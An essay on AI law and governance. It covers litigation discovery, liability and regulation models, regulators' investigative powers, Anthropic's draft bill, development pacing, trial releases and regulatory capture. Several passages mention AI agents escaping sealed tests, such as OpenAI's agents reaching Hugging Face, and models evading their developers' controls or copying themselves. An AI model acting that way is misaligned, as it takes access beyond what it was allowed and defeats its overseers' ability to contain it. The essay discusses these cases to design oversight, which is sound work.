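A lawsuit can force a company to reveal things that no disclosure law covers. Before trial, each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The plaintiff's lawyers choose what to ask the company for, and they have a strong reason to find whatever it would rather hide.

Elon Musk's case against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, shows how much a lawsuit can force a company to reveal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read from his private diary to the jury, and Tasha McCauley, a former board member, described a "toxic culture of lying". Musk's case concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, but Florida used the evidence in its own complaint a few weeks later. None of the four frontier AI laws would have required OpenAI to disclose the diary. However, the diary is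 weak evidence of how the company tests its models, and lawyers naturally quote the worst lines.

Chat records can lead to a criminal investigation. State prosecutors opened one after reading a university gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

Most of this evidence never becomes public, because the great majority of viable tort claims settle. Suppose a family has a 60% chance of winning $20 million, so its claim is worth $12 million. The developer expects to lose the same amount, plus another $30 million in other lawsuits if its internal documents come out at trial. Both sides then prefer any confidential settlement between $12 million and $42 million to a trial, and the developer will pay more for secrecy if the documents are more damaging.

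A confidential settlement still deters the developer, which may pay more than it would have lost in court. But regulators and other victims don't learn what went wrong, and the court doesn't decide how the law applies to AI. In January 2026, for example, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits without disclosing the terms.

Legislatures can limit this secrecy. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars courts from concealing a public hazard and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. A frontier AI law could go further and require developers to send the regulator any safety evidence they produce in a lawsuit, even if they settle. The regulator would then receive documents it might not have known to ask for.

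### Combining liability with rules

Rules and liability can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a regulator that can't tell which companies pose the greatest risk, so it must set the same minimum safety standard for all of them. Companies that know they are more dangerous do more than the minimum, because they expect to pay more if something goes wrong. The regulator can therefore set a lower minimum than if it relied on the rule alone. But if companies have too few assets or too little chance of being sued, none does more than the minimum, and the regulator should set it as if liability didn't exist.

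Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that companies can't predict how much care a court will demand. A company in their model chooses its level of care, x, to minimise

C(x) + A(x) × R(x)

where C is the cost of care, A is the expected harm and R is the chance that a court will later find that x wasn't enough.

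Suppose each week of testing costs $1 million, and x weeks leave an expected harm of $100 million ÷ x. The best amount for society is 10 weeks, which costs $10 million and leaves $10 million of expected harm. If courts are equally likely to demand 9 or 11 weeks, the developer tests for 11 to be safe. But suppose there is a 75% chance that a court will demand only 4 weeks and a 25% chance that it will demand 28. The average is still 10 weeks, but the developer tests for only 5, because 28 weeks would cost too much and 5 are enough for most courts. Kolstad and colleagues prove more generally that a little uncertainty about what courts will demand leads to too much care, while a lot leads to too little. Uncertainty is probably high for frontier AI because there are hardly any court decisions.

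Now suppose a regulator requires at least 5 weeks of testing. Kolstad and colleagues assume that this rules out any lower standard in court and raises the probability of each higher one proportionately. The developer in the example would then be certain that a court would demand 28 weeks. It would expect to pay for any harm, so it would test for 10 weeks, the ideal amount, to keep its total costs down.

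Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on how courts respond to the rule. If the lenient courts raised their standard from 4 weeks to 5, the developer would still test for 5 weeks and the rule would change nothing. A small minimum is therefore not a reliable way to get companies to take much more care, although it does stop the most careless ones from falling below it.

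A legislature can weaken the combination of rules and liability by treating compliance as a complete defence. In the example, the developer would test for exactly 5 weeks and owe nothing for the $20 million of expected harm that remained. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such liability shields give companies less reason to go beyond the rules and could freeze safety practices at an early stage. Courts normally treat compliance as evidence of care but not as conclusive proof, so a developer that knows about a danger the rule missed still has a reason to deal with it.

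## Who decides when the written terms run out?

In a negligence case, a judge decides after the harm has occurred what a careful developer should have done. Every law with gaps leaves decisions like this to somebody. When a private contract has gaps, the owner of the asset usually decides, but nobody owns a statute, so a legislature has to choose who will hold this residual authority.

*Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003) compares three possible decision-makers. A legislature makes law in advance and changes it slowly. A court can adapt the law to a new case, but it has to wait until somebody sues or prosecutes, since a judge who went looking for cases would no longer be neutral. A regulator can investigate on its own initiative, stop conduct that looks dangerous and revise its rules as it learns. Similarly, a police officer can stop someone for dangerous driving before there has been a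 crash, though a court still decides whether to convict the driver.

Waiting for a lawsuit works worst when the law is unclear. Victims who can't tell whether the law covers what happened to them may never sue, so courts get few chances to clarify it. But the companion paper *Law enforcement under incomplete law* (2002) warns that regulators are expensive and may stop useful activities.

Pistor and Xu therefore prefer a regulator only under two conditions. The harm has to be large and reach people beyond those who dealt with the company. The regulator also has to be able to standardise the conduct, or describe the typical dangerous actions well enough to look for them at many companies. Otherwise they would leave the decision to courts. For example, American legislatures have mostly let judges decide what company directors owe their shareholders, because directors can neglect shareholders'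 interests in too many ways to list, and usually only those shareholders lose money.

### Stolen electricity and misleading share offers

In late nineteenth-century Germany, some people connected their homes to the power lines without paying. The country's highest court acquitted them because the criminal code defined theft as taking a thing, and the court didn't consider electricity a thing. The legislature had to add a new offence in 1900. English and American courts were more willing to interpret the law broadly enough to cover electricity, but in 1993 an English court refused to extend it further to people who had fraudulently used telephone lines. Judges are especially cautious in criminal cases because people need fair warning of what counts as a crime.

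Pistor and Xu's main evidence comes from the English stock market. Nineteenth-century promoters sold shares with misleading prospectuses, and the Larceny Act of 1861 made it a crime for directors to include statements they knew to be false. But the act didn't cover leaving out bad news, and prosecutors found intent hard to prove. In civil cases, judges hesitated to hold directors liable for careless misstatements until Parliament made them liable in 1890. Each correction came after investors had lost money, and promoters kept finding new methods. The London Stock Exchange gradually began to screen companies and require disclosures, becoming a private regulator. Regulators also emerged in the United States and Germany.

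Because these countries had different politics, the common pattern supports the theory that slow courts were part of the reason. The pattern is weaker evidence that regulators protected investors better. Pistor and Xu also assume that legislators, judges and regulators all try to serve the public, so they don't address the most common objection to giving officials more discretion.

### Applying the test to frontier AI

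Frontier AI includes conduct of several kinds, and Pistor and Xu's test gives a different answer for each.

| Conduct | Can a regulator describe it in advance? | Who could suffer | Best holder of residual authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters outside computers without permission | Yes | Many people | Regulator |
| A company keeps model weights on a poorly protected server | Largely | Many people | Regulator |
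| A chatbot gives one customer bad advice | Hardly, because advice varies so much | Mostly that customer | Courts |
| A safety team stops looking for a dangerous ability too soon | Not yet | Many people | Regulator that can write rules as evidence arrives |

The last row is the hardest case. Pistor and Xu think enforcement falls furthest short when the possible harm is great but nobody knows enough to describe the conduct that causes it. They would let a regulator bring new conduct under its control once the evidence justifies it. The US Securities Act of 1933, for instance, lets the Securities and Exchange Commission "make, amend, and rescind" rules. This approach fits frontier AI well, provided the regulator has the staff and access to notice the evidence.

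### Regulators that can update and investigate

California's Office of Emergency Services can't add a category to SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, and nothing in the law lets it order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. LawAI recommends giving it both powers. The office could then compel records and testimony, tell a developer which questions to investigate, bring in outside experts to examine the systems involved, and publish what it finds. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

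Adding a reporting category is a modest use of discretion, but it applies only to future incidents. If an agent did something no existing category covered, the office could require reports of the next such incident but would still depend on its investigative powers to learn about the first.

The AI Office has much stronger powers under the EU AI Act, and would normally start by requesting documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Their access may extend to the source code. The office can then require the company to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It doesn't need a judge's approval, though the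 company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The European Commission can also decide that a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk, so a developer can't escape the strictest duties just by training more efficiently. These powers are nearly untested, because the October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic involve only the first step.

### Courts that read a law by its purpose

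A court can fill a gap in a law without new powers by interpreting the law according to its purpose. LawAI used this method when it argued that the EU's duty to report serious incidents covers attacks by a model. The Code of Practice applies the same method to its own commitments because AI changes quickly.

Having courts interpret a law broadly, according to its purpose, is the easiest way to update it, but a suitable case may take years to reach a court, and companies can't be sure of the result beforehand. Fair warning is again a problem when the penalty is a large fine. A court could reduce that problem by adopting the broad interpretation for future incidents and imposing a small fine, or none, for the first. Purpose is also a poor guide when a law has several purposes. A judge could read the EU AI Act as protecting the public from dangerous models, or as letting companies do research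 without interference until they sell something, and there is support for each reading in the Act.

### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico revealed on October 16, 2026, would leave the decision to block a model to a judge. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that an evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade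 a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

A high standard of proof makes it hard to act on a small chance of a very large harm. Suppose a model has a fault with a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of damage if the model is released now, and the developer could fix it during a delay that costs $100 million. The expected harm is $500 million, so the delay is worth its cost, as it would be at any probability above 1% ($100 million ÷ $10 billion). But a judge who thought an "imminent" risk had to be more likely than not would refuse to order the delay.

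Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to critics that the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should guard against its abuse. But he said "the bar can't be so high" that nobody ever uses it, and compared the procedure to that for urgent dangers at work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He added that the government's only source of information from inside the company might be the evaluator the company had chosen.

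American law contains both approaches. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires officials to go to court before they shut down a dangerous workplace, although a judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without hearing from the employer. In a mine, where an hour's delay can be fatal, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out at once, and the operator can appeal later. The mine rule seems to fit a frontier model that is spreading through other companies' computers better than one that its developer plans to release next month, for which there is time to hold a hearing first, as the workplace rule requires.

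Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives the government almost no power to write rules and less power to shut down models. Yet he also gave the best argument for these limits, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those two powers more easily than any others in the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz quotes this argument in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

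According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the draft bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. But Cimino wrote that it wouldn't replace the government's national security powers or export controls. Export restrictions had already forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models from June 12 until July 1. If Congress passed both the broad ban and a vague exception for national security, a court would have to decide which one applied to the next suspension.

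Cimino also pointed out that the draft would let a judge halt a company's internal use of a model and would require reports when a model escapes and gains access to outside systems. Both provisions respond to the summer's incidents. Anthropic said it would revise the parts that override state law and was considering how to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators.

### Amodei's waiting period

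On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a stronger role for government in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams) reports that the government could block models that failed independent safety tests. Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

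The speed limit, which would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, is the easiest part to enforce. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, with an exception for safety work. An enforcer with access to the company's logs could check the dates without having to prove that a model was dangerous. The wait would give evaluators time to find evidence, and only the extension would depend on an official's judgement.

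A wait of two to three months could still shrink American companies' lead over Chinese ones, which Amodei thinks is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the wait delayed the next model by its full length, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead, and this would happen again with each generation unless China adopted a similar rule. Companies could also argue over what counts as safety work, or whether a slightly altered model is new.

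Critics disagreed about whether the government would get too much power or too little. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would settle in advance what happens to such a system, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covers.

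Mowshowitz's criticism is more practical. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he welcomed the proposals but asked who would decide whether a risk assessment was good enough, since a company could write one document for the law and follow another. He strongly agreed with Amodei that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with regulation shouldn't protect a company from liability. The position on states is a clear change from the October draft, which would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

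Congress may be more receptive in 2027. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The White House may still oppose a bill.

### Deciding after a trial

A regulator could also wait to decide until a small group of users has tried the model. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show mathematically why this can work better than making companies pay for harm. They assume that developers are more optimistic about risk than the rest of society, and that the regulator can't see how optimistic each one is.

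Suppose a model would bring $30 million of benefits in the short run and another $30 million in the long run, all earned by the developer. The regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case a full release would cause $200 million of harm in each period. A trial with 5% of users would cause 5% of the benefits and harm. For simplicity, assume that a trial and a full release would both always reveal whether the model is dangerous.

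| Decision ($ million) | Short run | Long run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, withdraw if dangerous | 30 − 0.30 × 200 = −30 | 0.70 × 30 = 21 | −9 |
| Run a trial, release if safe | 1.5 − 0.30 × 10 = −1.5 | 0.70 × 30 = 21 | 19.5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trial is the best choice. But a developer that sees only a 1% chance of danger will release the model to everyone, even if it has to pay for all the harm. In the short run, it expects to gain $28 million (30 − 0.01 × 200) from a full release and only $1.4 million from a trial. It expects the same long-run result either way.

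To make this developer choose the trial, the regulator would have to charge more than $3 billion for a harm of $200 million. A developer that shared the regulator's view of the risk would then expect to pay about $45 million during the trial (0.30 × 0.05 × $3 billion) and would abandon a trial worth running. The regulator can't set the right charge for each developer because it can't tell them apart, but it can require a trial from both and use the results to decide.

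Guerreiro and colleagues point to existing schemes of this kind. More than 50 financial regulators let companies test products on a limited number of customers, an approach Britain introduced in 2015. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it limited access to its Claude Mythos model to selected users while it studied the risks.

The result depends on the regulator judging the risk better than the developer does. It also assumes that harm grows with the number of users and that withdrawing the model ends the harm. Neither assumption necessarily holds for agents that can copy themselves or break into other systems. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test that was meant to have no outside users. A trial suits risks such as bad medical advice or help with fraud much better than the risk of losing control.

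The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the proposal, developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would work only if the centre had enough staff to test on time. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, an understaffed centre could hold up every model in the country. A short deadline with one justified extension would limit both problems.

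### A stop written into a contract

Developers can give an outsider authority over them without waiting for a law. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes putting an independent supervisor inside each frontier developer, with an employee's access and a contractual right to stop the company from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged for can warn and publish, but they can't stop the company from acting.

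Developers would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, so no company could stop its own supervisor's pay. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the idea from banking. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks agreed to let their clearing house examine members and expel those that did not pass, and government supervision came later.

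A contract can list the actions that a supervisor may stop, but someone still has to judge whether a particular risk justifies stopping them. The contract gives that judgement to someone outside the company who can see its records. Such a contract could be in force within months, while Congress is still debating.

It is weakest when it matters most, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit. A company facing a stop that would cost it years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. A company that never signs isn't bound at all, and would gain if its rivals had to stop. They suggest that the contract should take effect only once enough companies have signed, and that investors, insurers and cloud providers should demand supervision. In the end they think a law is necessary. (Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which gives them an interest in the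 idea.)

Having the authority to stop something doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but it had not used the strongest of those powers when the bank collapsed in 2023.

### The Pentagon and "otherwise manipulate"

Officials can also use a vague power too readily. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

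Federal procurement law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to spy on its users or interfere with how it works. Congress couldn't list every way to tamper with a product, so it ended the list with a general phrase. Whether the law covered a supplier that openly wanted limits on the use of its own model then depended largely on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate."

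On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A supplier that can retrain a model or make it refuse requests can manipulate it in the everyday sense, but so can almost any company that updates its software. This reading therefore lets officials choose whom to designate.

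The rest of the list supports a narrower reading. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and sabotage, malicious functions and stolen data all suggest hostile or secret interference. A company that states its terms before signing a contract is doing something quite different, and if the Pentagon dislikes the terms, it can buy from someone else. But a military commander may reasonably worry about a supplier that could change a system during an operation, whatever its motives.

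Anthropic did better in California, where it challenged a parallel designation under a different law. It won a preliminary ruling on March 26, as Faegre Drinker's *national policy framework for artificial intelligence and other developments* reports. In August the court found that this designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

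The case's warning about broad powers applies to frontier AI laws as well as to the Pentagon. A phrase such as "unacceptable risk" would let an official respond to a danger nobody had foreseen, but also punish a company for its politics. Courts can correct such misuse, but a company may lose customers while it waits months for a ruling, and two courts may disagree, as they did here.

### What inspectors know

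Removing all discretion in response would be a mistake. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, measured what a regulator's own judgement was worth. The researchers worked again with the pollution board in Gujarat, this time on government inspections instead of private audits. They doubled the rate of inspections for a randomly chosen half of 960 factories and allocated the extra visits among those factories at random. The board still chose where to send its other inspectors.

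The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators during these visits than during the ones the board chose itself. The board evidently had a good idea of which factories polluted most, perhaps from complaints or earlier visits, and concentrated on them. Half the factories could expect less than one inspection a year, while those the board suspected most might get ten.

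The researchers used the results to model the board's behaviour and separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of choosing them at random. They estimated that inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, while the finding that random visits caught fewer extreme violators is more direct evidence.

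The board had discretion over where to inspect, which is much less dangerous than discretion over whom to shut down, because an unjustified visit took only an afternoon of a factory owner's time. This suggests giving an AI regulator wide freedom to choose which developers, models and records to examine, and narrower freedom to block a release or impose a fine. The regulator should also make a few random inspections, which would catch some problems that nobody suspected and make it harder for officials to ignore a company they favour. With five or so developers, it can inspect each of them every year and use its judgement mainly to decide what to examine closely.

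### Capture and its remedies

Economists say an industry has captured its regulator when officials serve the companies they supervise. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of this. In August 2026 he called a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted it would lead to "pure regulatory capture" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

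Delays and legal fees are harder on small developers than on large ones. But most current laws and bills reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, so a startup would face them only after it had grown. The stronger argument for Sacks's position is that a regulator could let established companies help write the tests, which could then suit those companies' models and methods.

Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. American aviation officials let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator that depends on developers for computing power, training and future jobs would also be tempted to go easy on them. Pistor and Xu point out that taking away the regulator's powers wouldn't solve this, because courts would still be too slow to prevent the harm.

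Three safeguards limit both lenience and abuse. The rules could require an official who blocks a model, or who decides not to after a serious warning, to record her reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish every override with the name of the person responsible, and would review decisions not to act as well as decisions to act. A court could also check the written reasons. An official would find it harder to defend a block if the danger she stated applied equally to a rival's model she had not blocked.

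A right of appeal works only if appeals are heard quickly. One arrangement would let an official stop a model for a few days on her own authority in an emergency. The stop would then end unless an independent body or a judge extended it. The judge could ask for reasonable grounds in the first week and for stronger evidence as investigators had more time to find it. This would address Mowshowitz's worry about speed without making a company wait months for a hearing.

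Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider powers they granted when they knew less. The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft by the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, contained two sections of duties for developers that would have ended after three years, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's restrictions on state laws would also have lasted three years. Matching the two periods matters because developers might have to follow neither federal nor state rules if the federal duties ended first. An expiry date also gives companies a reason to delay and lobby until the law lapses, so it suits emergency orders and experimental powers better than basic duties such as reporting incidents.
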